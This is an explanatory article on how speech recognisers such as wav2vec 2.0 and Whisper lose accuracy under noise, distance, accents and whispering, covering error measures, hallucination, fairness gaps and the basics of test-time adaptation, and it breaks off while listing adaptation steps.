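# Adapting speech and sound models at test time to unfamiliar acoustic conditions

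## How speech models make predictions and what test-time adaptation changes

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into text. Today's systems are neural networks, and a developer sets a network's adjustable numbers, called weights, by training the network on many hours of speech. Related models label everyday sounds, classify the emotion in a voice, or answer spoken questions. The developer usually freezes the weights after training, so the same model processes whatever audio users send.

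That audio often differs from the training data, a difference researchers call distribution shift. Noise, an echoing room, a cheap microphone, an unfamiliar accent or singing can each cause it. The term "wild acoustic conditions" refers to an uncontrolled mixture of such changes. Liu, Huang and Wang (2023), in *Advancing Test-Time Adaptation in Wild Acoustic Test Settings*, tested wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech recogniser, on audiobook recordings like those in its training data and on karaoke singing. Its word error rate, a measure explained below, was 8.6% on the audiobooks and 60.1% on the singing.

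Test-time adaptation is meant to recover some of the lost accuracy by adjusting the model while it is in use, with only the incoming audio to learn from. Following one utterance through a model shows how this could work.

### From waveform to text

A microphone recording reaches the model as a long series of numbers, called samples, usually 16,000 per second. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced a model that takes this raw series as its input. Seven convolutional layers (small filters that slide along the signal) shorten the series, moving 5 positions at a time in the first layer and 2 in each of the others. These steps multiply to 320 samples, so this front end produces one vector of numbers every 20 milliseconds. Each vector summarises a 25-millisecond slice of sound, called a frame. A three-second utterance of 48,000 samples becomes just under 150 frames.

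The frames then pass through a Transformer, a network that can use all the other frames when computing each frame's vector. This context matters because the same 25 milliseconds of sound may belong to different letters in different words. The part of a model that turns audio into these vectors is called the encoder.

The last layer converts each frame's vector into one score per possible output. *E-BATS* (Dong, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) uses 32 outputs: the 26 letters and six special classes, including the apostrophe and a "blank". The softmax function turns each frame's scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for that frame. This produces a table of probabilities for the utterance, with one row per frame and one column per class.

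The table has far more rows than the sentence has letters. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) handles this with a rule that merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. If a hyphen stands for the blank, the frame sequences CC-A-TT and -C-A-T- both become CAT. A blank between two identical letters keeps both, so a CTC model can spell "hello". For the same reason, C-A-A-T becomes CAAT. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the sequences that spell CAT, which looks like a mistake. The quickest way to get a transcript is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable class in every row and applies the rule.

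In training, the probability of a transcript is the sum over every frame sequence that reduces to it, and the probability of one frame sequence is the product of its frame probabilities:

P(text | audio) = Σ over matching sequences of p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

The product assumes that, given the audio, the choice at one frame does not depend on the choice at another. A CTC model can therefore compute all its rows at once, which makes it fast. But as Tabrej and colleagues explain, the assumption also makes the model poor at capturing which letters tend to follow which. Developers often compensate by adding a separate language model and replacing greedy decoding with beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts and ranks them by the acoustic score plus a weighted language-model score.

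An autoregressive model works differently, starting at the encoder. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known example, OpenAI's Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. Whisper starts from a spectrogram, which records the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands over 25-millisecond windows that begin 10 milliseconds apart. A 30-second segment gives 3,000 windows, which a convolution halves to 1,500 positions before the encoder's Transformer blocks process them.

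A second network, the decoder, then writes the text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the distribution for token number i as

pᵢ = P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, h, c)

where h is the encoder's output and c is a short prompt that fixes such things as the language and whether to transcribe or translate. The decoder adds the chosen token to its own input and runs again, until it produces a marker for the end of the text.

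Because every token depends on the earlier ones, the decoder also learns what text usually looks like. That helps with mumbled words, but it can also produce text with no basis in the sound. Radford and colleagues found that early versions of Whisper tried to fill in speakers' names, because so many training transcripts contained them, and nearly always got them wrong. An early mistake can also spread, since the wrong token becomes part of the input for all later ones. A CTC model's table has a fixed set of rows for a given recording, whereas each row in an autoregressive model depends on what the decoder has already written. Any method that adjusts a model using its own predictions has to account for this difference.

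Transducers, common in live captioning and other streaming uses, combine the two designs. They process the audio frame by frame, as a CTC model does, but each prediction also depends on the earlier non-blank outputs.

### Measuring errors and noise

Word error rate (WER) compares a transcript with the words that the speaker actually said:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words spoken

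Suppose someone says the ten-word sentence "please turn the kitchen lights off before you go upstairs", and the model returns "please turn chicken lights off before you go up stairs". The model has deleted "the", substituted "chicken" for "kitchen" and "up" for "upstairs", and inserted "stairs". These four errors over ten words give a WER of 40%.

Half of those errors come from a single space that no reader would mind. Radford and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. When they standardised spelling and formatting before scoring, the measured WER fell by up to 50% on several datasets, usually because of a quirk such as split contractions. WERs are therefore hard to compare between papers that clean up text differently, and an improvement of a point or two can come from formatting alone. WER also has no upper limit, because a model can insert any number of words. *Continual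 Test-time Adaptation for End-to-end Speech Recognition on Noisy Speech* (Lin, Huang and Lee, 2024) reports a WER above 100% for one adapted model on speech mixed with the noise of neighbours.

The usual measure of noisiness is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 5 dB about three times, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. A difference of a few decibels matters, so a mislabelled test set can mislead. Lin and colleagues note that an earlier paper reported noise at 10 dB, but its code and results suggest 5 dB.

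SNR measures how strong the noise is relative to the speech, but not what kind of noise it is. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an unadapted wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 65.0% with air-conditioner noise at 0 dB and 44.4% with typing noise at the same level. One plausible reason is that typing leaves gaps where the speech is clean, while an air conditioner runs continuously.

### Measuring uncertainty

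WER needs a correct transcript, and a model in use does not have one. It does have its own probabilities, and entropy condenses a row of them into one number for how undecided the prediction is:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Suppose a frame has only three classes, with scores of 4, 2 and 0. Raising e to each score gives about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63.0. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. They contribute roughly 0.12, 0.25 and 0.07 to the entropy, which totals 0.44 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if one class had all the probability, and it would reach its maximum of ln 3, about 1.10, if the three classes were equally likely. With 32 classes, the maximum is about 3.47. Liu and colleagues class a frame as high-entropy if its entropy is above 0.4 times the maximum for its number of classes. For three classes that threshold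 is about 0.44, almost exactly the entropy of the example frame.

The entropy formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the entropy would still be 0.44 if the correct letter were the second one. Doubling all three scores, to 8, 4 and 0, cuts the entropy to about 0.09 without changing the chosen letter. A drop in entropy therefore improves a transcript only if the change that produced it also gives the correct classes the highest scores.

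### Changes in the sound and changes in the words

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines two basic kinds of distribution shift, where x is the audio and y is the text or class that goes with it. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs from training, but the right answer for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. In label shift, the frequency of each answer, p(y), differs from training, but the way each answer sounds, p(x | y), stays the same.

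Liu and colleagues count new speakers, background noise and altered pronunciation (including accents and singing) as covariate shift, and new subject matter as label shift. For a classifier of environmental sounds, label shift might occur when the microphone is moved from a street to a wood, where birds are more common and engines rarer.

Real recordings usually combine both kinds of shift. A surgeon dictating notes on a busy ward adds background noise and specialist vocabulary. Songs have stretched vowels and wide swings in pitch, along with words that people rarely use in conversation. Accents don't fit the definition neatly because they can also change p(y | x). For example, some American speakers pronounce "pen" the way others pronounce "pin", so the same sound can correspond to a different word.

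Many adaptation methods assume pure covariate shift. Dong and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that both p(y) and p(y | x) stay fixed. This assumption is convenient, and it is reasonable for a fan in the background, but it fits an unfamiliar topic much less well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that changes in vocabulary remain hard to adapt to, because the incoming audio comes with no text in the new style for a language model to learn from.

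### What test-time adaptation may use

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) sets out the restrictions that define test-time adaptation. The method receives a trained model and the data now arriving, which has no transcripts or other labels. It cannot use the data the model was trained on, called the source data. The trained model before any adjustment is called the source model.

Other ways of preparing a model for new conditions need more, or need it earlier:

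| Approach | Data it needs | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training on augmented data | Labelled source data, artificially distorted | Before release |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Labelled recordings from the new conditions | Before use in those conditions |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled source data and a collection of unlabelled recordings from the new conditions | Before use in those conditions |
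| Test-time training | Labelled source data with an extra label-free task, then the incoming data | During training and again in use |
| Test-time adaptation | The source model and the incoming data | In use |

Augmentation is the most familiar of these. Developers add noise or echo to the training audio, or use SpecAugment, which stretches the spectrogram in time and blanks out random frequency bands and time spans. They must anticipate the conditions the model will meet, and Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapt in the Wild* that anticipating every shift may be infeasible. A large and varied training set also helps considerably, and the original Whisper relied on that variety instead of augmentation. Liu and colleagues compared an unadapted English-only Whisper with an adapted wav2vec 2.0 of similar size on audiobook speech with artificial noise. The adapted model did better in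 the lightest noise (a WER of 10.7% against 13.9%) but much worse in the heaviest (56.5% against 36.8%), even though wav2vec 2.0 was trained on audiobooks.

Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct remedy when labelled recordings exist. Unsupervised domain adaptation doesn't need those labels, but Lin, Li and Lee (2022), in *Listen, Adapt, Better WER*, identify three obstacles. Privacy or storage limits may make the source data unavailable. Collecting enough new recordings and retraining on them takes time. The method also assumes that the new recordings all come from the same conditions, which does not hold when a phone moves from a kitchen to a train.

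Test-time adaptation avoids these obstacles, but it has to learn from the model's own output, which is a much weaker training signal. The most common method is to minimise entropy, which means adjusting the model so that its predictions on the new data become more confident. The evidence for this comes from experiments on corrupted images, in which Wang and colleagues found that confident predictions were more often correct and that heavier corruption went with higher entropy. They also found that the method can increase errors. A classifier trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of digits in photographs of house numbers before entropy minimisation and 79.8% after it. A domain adaptation method with access to both datasets reduced the error to 38.7%. Making predictions more confident is unlikely to help when most of them are wrong to begin with.

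The definition is not precise. Some methods keep a small summary of the source data. Dong and colleagues, for instance, store averages of the model's internal vectors on source speech, but no recordings. Developers may also have used labelled data beforehand to choose settings such as the size of each update. Extra computation alone does not count as adaptation. A wider beam search, for example, may improve a transcript but does not change the model. The 2026 survey by Niu and colleagues also excludes the temporary values that a decoder keeps while it generates output, since those are part of ordinary prediction.

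### Normalisation layers

Much of the early work on test-time adaptation dealt with images, and it centred on one component. Normalisation layers sit between a network's other layers and keep the numbers that pass through them in a steady range. Each one subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learned in training:

output = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

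Normalisation layers differ in which numbers they use to compute μ and σ. Batch normalisation takes one feature at a time and averages it over all the examples in a batch. It keeps running averages of these statistics during training and uses the stored values afterwards. If fog or a poor camera moves a feature away from its usual range, the stored values no longer fit. Recomputing μ and σ from the batch of test images remedies this and takes little computation. In experiments by Wang and colleagues on heavily corrupted images in ten classes, this step alone cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%. Their own method, Tent, also adjusts the scales γ and shifts β, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, to lower the entropy. It reached an error of 14.3%.

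Most speech models use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the uneven length of utterances, which makes averages across a batch awkward. Layer normalisation computes μ and σ from the features of a single frame, and recomputes them for every input, both in training and in use. If a frame's features are 2, 4 and 6 and a change in the sound doubles them to 4, 8 and 12, the normalised values stay the same. If the change raises only the last feature, from 6 to 12, normalisation does not remove the distortion. The layer stores no statistics that could be out of date, so replacing stored statistics, which worked so well for images, is not an option here.

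Batch statistics would suit live speech poorly in any case. *Adapt in the Wild* reports that they are unreliable when a batch mixes several kinds of shift, contains too few examples, or is dominated by some classes. A recogniser that handles one utterance at a time easily meets all three conditions. In the paper's image experiments, Tent on a batch-normalised network degraded severely when batches had fewer than eight images. Networks with layer normalisation, or the similar group normalisation, were more stable, but they could also fail under severe corruption, sometimes by assigning every image to the same class.

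Adjusting γ and β does carry over to speech, but it achieves less on its own. On noisy recordings from the CHiME-3 dataset, Lin and colleagues (2022) report a WER of 31.2% before adaptation, 28.8% after adjusting only the layer-normalisation scales and shifts, and 25.0% after adjusting the convolutional front end as well. The model's design may be part of the reason. According to Baevski and colleagues, the version of wav2vec 2.0 pre-trained on the LibriSpeech audiobooks has no layer normalisation in the front end, which is the first part of the model to process the noisy audio.

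### Episodic and continual adaptation

Methods also differ in what they do with the adjusted weights after a prediction. Episodic adaptation resets the model to its source weights after each recording or batch. If θ₀ is the source weights, xₜ is the t-th recording and A is the adaptation procedure, the weights used for that recording are θₜ = A(θ₀, xₜ). Continual adaptation starts from the weights used for the previous recording, so θₜ = A(θₜ₋₁, xₜ).

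Episodic adaptation resets the model after each recording, which limits the harm of a bad update to that recording. This also discards any useful adaptation, so when a user dictates for an hour beside the same fan, the model has to adapt to the noise again for every sentence. Continual adaptation can build on earlier recordings, but errors can also accumulate until the model collapses and produces confident but useless output.

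The order of prediction and update also varies. By default, Tent predicts before it updates, so a batch of images benefits only from updates made on earlier batches. A method that resets after every utterance can't use this order, because it would discard each update before using it. It has to update the model on a recording and then run the same recording through again, which makes the user wait longer for the text.

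## Measuring how unfamiliar sound changes a model whose weights stay fixed

Before adapting a model to new conditions, a developer needs to know how the unadapted model performs in them. Measuring this gives a baseline for judging any later improvement. It also shows which kind of mistake is most common, which affects the choice of remedy. Adaptation might help a recogniser that confuses similar words in an echoing room, but changing the weights cannot recover quiet speech that an app discards before the recogniser receives it.

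### Where the shift comes from

Liu and colleagues list four sources of shift: speaker, noise, pronunciation and subject matter. They leave out the room and the microphone, which fit best alongside noise. The microphone alone can affect transcription quality considerably. *MUSCAT* (2026), a benchmark of scientific conversations, compares Whisper's transcripts of recordings from three devices. Whisper's English results were up to 29% better with microphones in glasses worn by the speaker than with a device called the OWL.

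To find out what each change does, a test has to vary one and hold the rest steady:

| Source of shift | Examples | A comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | New voice, different age, speech disorder | Many people reading the same sentences |
| Noise, room and microphone | Traffic, other voices, echo, distance | One performance recorded both close up and across the room |
| Pronunciation | Accent, whispering, singing | The same people reading a passage normally and in a whisper |
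| Text | Names, technical terms, a second language | The same speaker and microphone with different scripts |

Changes in the text are easy to overlook because they may barely affect the overall WER. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed dictated messages to eleven current recognition systems. One of them, Deepgram Nova-3, transcribed 81.4% of the words in names correctly, compared with 91.1% of other words. Names made up 183 of the 10,776 words, so this gap added about 0.2 percentage points to the system's WER, even though a name may be the word that matters most to someone dictating a message to a colleague.

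### What a small labelled sample can show

Transcribing speech by hand is slow, so the labelled sample for each condition is usually small. Its design then matters more than its size.

Comparing recordings of different words can misrepresent the effect of noise. Mansoor and colleagues had one person read 73 messages in a quiet room and 17 other messages with a fan running. All eleven systems had a lower WER with the fan on, and Gemini 3.5 Transcribe's fell from 6.9% to 2.5%. The second set of messages was presumably easier, and Mansoor and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets. Recording the same text in both conditions avoids the problem, as does adding noise to existing recordings.

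Small samples also leave wide margins of error. On 16 whispered messages, Zoom Scribe had a WER of 34.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.2% to 60.2%. Mansoor and colleagues repeated the test on EARS, a collection in which 107 people read the same passage normally and in a whisper. Zoom's WER on the whispered readings was 25.0%, with an interval from 20.1% to 30.6%. The researchers calculated this interval by repeatedly resampling whole speakers instead of single clips, because clips from one person share a voice and tend to produce errors together. Even a hundred clips from one speaker are weak evidence of how well the system will transcribe another.

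The measured error rate also depends on which transcript is used for scoring. The reader in the dictation study departed from the script in 85 of 106 messages, often by repeating or correcting a word. In the quiet room, Gemini's WER was 6.9% when scored against the script but 3.7% when scored against what the reader actually said. The script is suited to testing whether the user gets the intended message, while the spoken version is suited to testing recognition.

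A single WER also doesn't show the types of error, so it helps to report wrong, missing and extra words separately. Mansoor and colleagues also separate recognition errors from faults in formatting, faults in handling a second language, and audio that the app never passed on. One formatting fault, writing numbers as words instead of digits or the reverse, made up 16.1% of the English errors of OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, although the system had recognised the numbers correctly.

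### How far accuracy falls

Liu and colleagues' results for an unadapted wav2vec 2.0 Base show how steeply errors can rise. They added Gaussian noise, a random hiss, to audiobook recordings at five strengths. The WER climbed from 8.6% on the clean recordings to 13.9%, 24.4%, 39.5%, 54.5% and finally 75.7%. (The paper prints an average of 31.6% for these six figures, but they average 36.1%.)

The kind of noise matters more as its level rises. At an SNR of 10 dB, air conditioner noise and typing noise gave similar WERs of 28.1% and 26.2%. At −10 dB, the WERs were 94.2% and 69.0%, a difference that a test at one mild noise level would have missed.

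The same model had a WER of 60.1% on singing, while the larger version of wav2vec 2.0 had 38.8%, so the high error was partly due to the particular model. All of these figures depend on the model tested, and recognisers have become more robust since wav2vec 2.0 came out in 2020.

Current models still perform poorly when the speaker is far from the microphone. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) describes the Far-Field ASR Leaderboard, which tests recognisers on speech from across a room. Fifteen people read sentences in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs nearly all echo. The researchers then simulated how each recording would sound through a distant microphone in 14 furnished rooms, with one or two noise sources. They reused the same sentences, voices and noise draws across conditions and measured the signal-to-noise ratio at the simulated microphone while the person was talking.

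The paper gives these results for the 15 leading systems among the 24 that it evaluated:

| Condition | Mean WER | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close microphone, no noise or echo | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Across a room, SNR of 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Across a room, SNR of 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| Across a room, SNR of −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

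The systems are almost indistinguishable on clean speech but nearly 30 points apart in the worst condition, so a model's clean score is a poor guide to how it will do in a noisy room. Compressed versions of Whisper, for instance, did about as well as the other systems on clean speech but did worst in heavy noise. Speakers walking while they talked added another 1.3 to 2.7 points on average, though this figure is less certain because the still and moving recordings do not match one to one.

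The simulation's accuracy is open to question, especially because most of the paper's authors work for Treble Technologies, which sells acoustic simulation software. They checked it against measurements in only one office, where the mean WER was 29.0% with the measured acoustics and 27.7% with the simulated ones. These means are close, but the results for some of the less robust models outside the leading group differed by up to 12.7 points. The test also covers only read English sentences, and 13 of the 15 speakers are non-native. It excludes services available only over the internet, because testing them would require sending those companies the recordings that Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard* keeps hidden.

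The AMI corpus provides a check from real meetings, recorded with both headsets and distant microphones. *Beyond the Lab* (Pind, 2026) reports that George Saon of IBM put WER on the distant recordings at 2.5 to 4 times that on the headset recordings, depending on the model. Pind is the founder of Treble Technologies, and the article promotes the leaderboard. IBM's own paper, *Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025), supports the lower part of the range. For the larger of its two recognisers, WER rises from 9.2% in the column that appears to be for the headset recordings to 26.1% on the distant ones. For the smaller, it rises from 9.4% to 26.7%, also about 2.8-fold. For the audio encoder on its own, it rises about 2.6-fold, from 11.3% to 29.0%.

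IBM included about 100 hours of AMI meetings in the training data and also trained the encoder with added noise. The distant microphone was therefore fairly familiar to these models, yet they still made almost three times as many errors. Some of the difficulty evidently comes from information that is lost over distance, which a closer match to the training data cannot restore.

Current models look far more robust in other tests. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available recognisers on English recordings degraded in several ways. On short prompted sentences, noise as strong as the speech (0 dB) raised the WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recogniser built around a language model, from 4.7% to only 7.4%, and strong echo raised it to only 5.0%. By contrast, the best system on the far-field leaderboard had a WER of 28.4% at comparable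 noise levels.

The two tests use different speakers, sentences and noises, so comparing them can't isolate a single cause. One likely contributor is that Ginjala and colleagues applied noise and echo separately, whereas the leaderboard combines them with distance. SNR alone is a poor guide to the errors a system will make in deployment.

### Missing words

Noise can make a recogniser leave words out instead of getting them wrong. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) compares commercial and open systems on clean and noisy versions of meetings. Deepgram Nova-3's WER rose from 31.7% on the clean versions to 50.3% on the noisy ones. The share of spoken words it left out rose from 22.9% to 41.7%, while the share it got wrong barely changed, from 7.2% to 7.4%. ElevenLabs Scribe v2's WER rose less, from 30.4% to 35.8%.

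Readers can often spot a garbled word but may not notice a missing sentence, so the whispering results of Mansoor and colleagues are more worrying than the averages suggest. Zoom Scribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe had nearly the same WER in the quiet room, 7.4% and 7.3%, but on whispered messages Zoom left out 28% of the words and GPT-Live-Transcribe left out 1%. The EARS recordings showed a difference in WER across many voices. With Zoom, 45 of the 107 speakers had a whispered WER of at least 20%, while none did with GPT-Live-Transcribe.

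Some of these losses happen before recognition starts. Many apps run a voice activity detector, a small model that decides whether audio contains speech. When Mansoor and colleagues put a detector that drops audio it classifies as silence in front of Whisper, the WER on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Their installation of Qwen3-ASR had a similar fault, losing 32.2% of whispered words with the default detector settings and 5.7% with more permissive ones. The permissive settings didn't make it write text during silence or do worse on normal speech.

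The cause of missing words is harder to find in a hosted service. Changing Zoom's rule for ending a segment only cut its missing words from 27.6% to 21.2%, and an outside tester can't tell whether a hidden detector or the recogniser drops the rest.

A system may also return no transcript. Mansoor and colleagues tested the eleven systems on audiobook sentences replayed in a room while several people talked in the background. WERs ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, mostly because of missing words. Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips. On the other 33 its WER was 40.3%, close to the best system's result on the full set, so counting the timeouts as recognition errors would lead a developer to fix the wrong problem.

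### Extra words and invented text

Extra words in a transcript have at least two different causes. One is that the recogniser may correctly transcribe sound that the user didn't want. On one test set of phone calls in *The Voice on the Line* (2026), the WER without background filtering was 23.2%, and inserted words accounted for 18.9 points of it. The recogniser wrote about 66 words for every minute that contained only background audio. These words may well be accurate, and the error is in choosing which speaker to transcribe.

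The other cause is invention, which researchers usually call hallucination. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to it. The study ran more than 13,000 clips of speech from AphasiaBank, a collection centred on people with a language disorder, through Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these hallucinations, 38% were explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence. Recordings with long pauses had more hallucinations.

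Pauses are a natural trigger for hallucinations because they leave the decoder with little information beyond the text it has already produced. Recordings without speech show the effect most clearly, since any output is an error. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper on such recordings in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of their non-speech inputs, according to the summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The text was often a repeated acknowledgement, a filler or a phrase typical of subtitles. Barański and colleagues also found that hallucinations were noticeably more common in files longer than 30 seconds, the length of the segments that Whisper processes.

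The rate at which Whisper invents text varies widely with the recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports rates for large-v3 from 63.1% on one collection of noises to 95.2% on a set of city sounds. A larger model does not reliably lower the rate, since large-v3 invented text more often than the small version of Whisper on two of the collections and less often on others.

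Newer designs reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about recognising whispered speech, used noise-only files to test several recognisers built on language models. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. The paper's own model, trained to account for uncertainty in the signal, wrote text for 4.5%. These rates and the Whisper figures come from different sets of files, so comparing them doesn't establish how much better the newer designs are.

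Whisper's decoder can also fall into a loop and repeat a phrase many times. Ginjala and colleagues provoked this by silencing 30% of each recording in scattered chunks, much like a bad phone connection. Whisper-small inserted 51,797 words across the test set, 86% of them from repetition. Whisper large-v3 inserted 10,365, 35% of them from repetition, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted 1,353, only 3% of them from repetition. wav2vec 2.0, which has no decoder that takes its own earlier output as input, produced almost no loops, although its overall WER was 58.9%.

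Repetition loops explain some word error rates (WERs) above 100%. In the noisiest far-field condition, Saini and colleagues measured a WER of 117% for Whisper-base and 137% for Whisper-tiny. The transcripts contained repeated phrases and made-up sentences, and were much longer than the speech.

Ginjala and colleagues link looping to how strongly a model compresses the audio before its language model receives it. Qwen3-ASR compresses the audio little, while IBM's Granite models compress it heavily, and about half of the words the Granite models inserted were repetitions. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on a handful of model families that also differ in their training data, as the researchers acknowledge.

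Invented words are harder to detect in ordinary speech than in silence, because a wrong word in speech might be a mishearing. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o mini to compare each transcript with the correct text and classify the errors. Its hallucination error rate is the share of recordings whose transcript GPT-4o mini classified as invented. For Whisper large-v3, this rate was 0.3% on audiobooks and 15.8% on recordings from homes.

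The new measure, hallucination rate, can differ widely between datasets with similar WERs. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 18.8% on speech from the US Supreme Court and 19.2% on medical consultations, but its hallucination rates were 15.4% and 4.5%, respectively. Atwany and colleagues measured distribution shift by how far a model's average internal vectors moved from their values on audiobooks. Across datasets, the increase in hallucination rate had a correlation of 0.91 with the size of this shift.

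The exact rates may be imprecise because GPT-4o mini read the two texts without hearing the audio, so it could mistake badly garbled words for inventions. It classified every transcript that one CTC model produced from a set of deliberately distorted recordings as invented. The CTC model's WER on that set was 109.8%. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator on 60% of test cases, while two humans agreed with each other on 71%.

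### Which speakers bear the errors

An average over all speakers can look acceptable while one group receives poor transcripts. Ginjala and colleagues examined this with Fair-Speech, a collection in which people across the United States read the same prompted sentences, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain a gap between groups. All nine recognisers had a higher WER for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group.

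The size of the gap depends on how one expresses it. The paper's main measure divides the highest group WER by the lowest:

| Recogniser | Black speakers | Group with the lowest WER | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 | 1.58 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 3.3% | 6.9 | 3.13 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 5.3% | 6.8 | 2.28 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 | 3.03 |

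Wav2vec 2.0 is the fairest model here by the ratio, but it gets two in five words wrong for Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR has a ratio nearly twice as high, yet it has a lower WER for every group and the smallest difference in percentage points. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's WER beside the ratio, which seems the only sensible approach.

The types of error also differ between groups. On Indian-accented English, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 19.0%, worse than the 17.6% of the much smaller Whisper-small. The larger model substituted fewer words but inserted far more. Its insertions equalled 9.6% of the words spoken, compared with 1.0% for American accents. Of those insertions, 43% were repetition loops and 9% changed the meaning. In one transcript, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". Tests on American speakers alone would have shown a clear improvement from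 the larger model.

Poor sound can widen or narrow the gaps in error rate between groups of speakers. On clean recordings, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most even of the nine models across accents. With noise at 10 dB, its WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian accents, from 4.6% to 3.9%. The ratio of WER between the worst and best accent groups rose from 1.82 to 2.96. Under severe dropouts, the corresponding ratio for ethnic groups shrank for every model because the transcripts became bad for everyone. A falling ratio is therefore evidence of fairer treatment only if the worst-served group's errors also fall.

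Inserting silence had the strangest effects. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a silence a quarter as long as the utterance, Whisper-small's WER grew more than fourfold for African accents but barely changed for Canadian accents. With longer silences, the gap between accents returned almost to its original size. For Whisper large-v3, a silence three quarters as long as the utterance reduced WER from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents but raised it from 7.7% to 30.4% for English accents. Some accent groups may contain as few as 50 recordings, and a few long repetition loops can shift a group's WER sharply, so the size of these effects could easily change with another sample. The broader finding, that the group with the highest WER on clean speech may not have the highest WER in poor conditions, is more secure.

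Gaps can also appear in one dataset but not in another, so a single dataset cannot establish whether a model is equally accurate for two groups. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 8.0% for both men and women on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, but 6.8% for men and 3.1% for women on Fair-Speech.

For people with speech disorders, the severity of the condition affects recognition accuracy more than the choice of system. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) covers dysarthria, a disorder caused by weak or poorly coordinated speech muscles. GPT-4o's WER was 0.9% for mild cases and 17.9% for moderate ones, and Whisper's was 1.6% and 17.7%. The standard deviation for GPT-4o in the moderate group was 27.9 points, larger than the mean. Many transcripts must have been almost correct while others were close to useless,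 so the group average describes few of them well.

### Spoken instructions and refusals

Besides transcribing speech, a spoken language model answers questions, follows instructions and should refuse some requests. WER is a weak substitute for measuring that behaviour. If a recogniser drops "not" from "do not send the draft to Anna", the WER is only 14%, but the instruction now means the opposite.

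The likely effect of poor sound depends on how the model is built. Saon and colleagues describe a two-step design for Granite-speech, which first transcribes the audio and then passes the transcript to an unchanged text model. Noise or an accent can therefore alter the answer only by altering the transcript. Other models process speech and text together, so the sound may influence the answer in ways that don't appear in a transcript. Saon and colleagues consider such models less safe because an attack that fails in text may succeed in audio. Their argument is about deliberate attacks and doesn't show that a humming refrigerator or a regional accent weakens refusals.

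The benchmarks by Saini, Mansoor, Ginjala and their colleagues score transcripts and don't measure how much unfamiliar sound affects instruction-following or refusals. Ginjala and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues (2026) on bias in spoken question answering, which is more relevant, but answering a factual question wrongly is a different failure from wrongly refusing a request.

A direct test would give the model each request as typed text, clean speech and degraded speech, then count completed instructions, refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. Asking the same model to transcribe each recording would help separate requests it misrecognised from those it transcribed correctly but still handled differently. For accents, several speakers would need to read identical requests, since a difference in wording alone could change whether the model refuses.

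## Adapting a speech recogniser to a single recording

With a CTC model, episodic adaptation usually takes six steps for each recording:

1. Run the recording through the source model to get a score for every class in every frame.
2. Compute a loss from the scores. A loss is a number that the updates should lower, and here it has to be one that needs no transcript.
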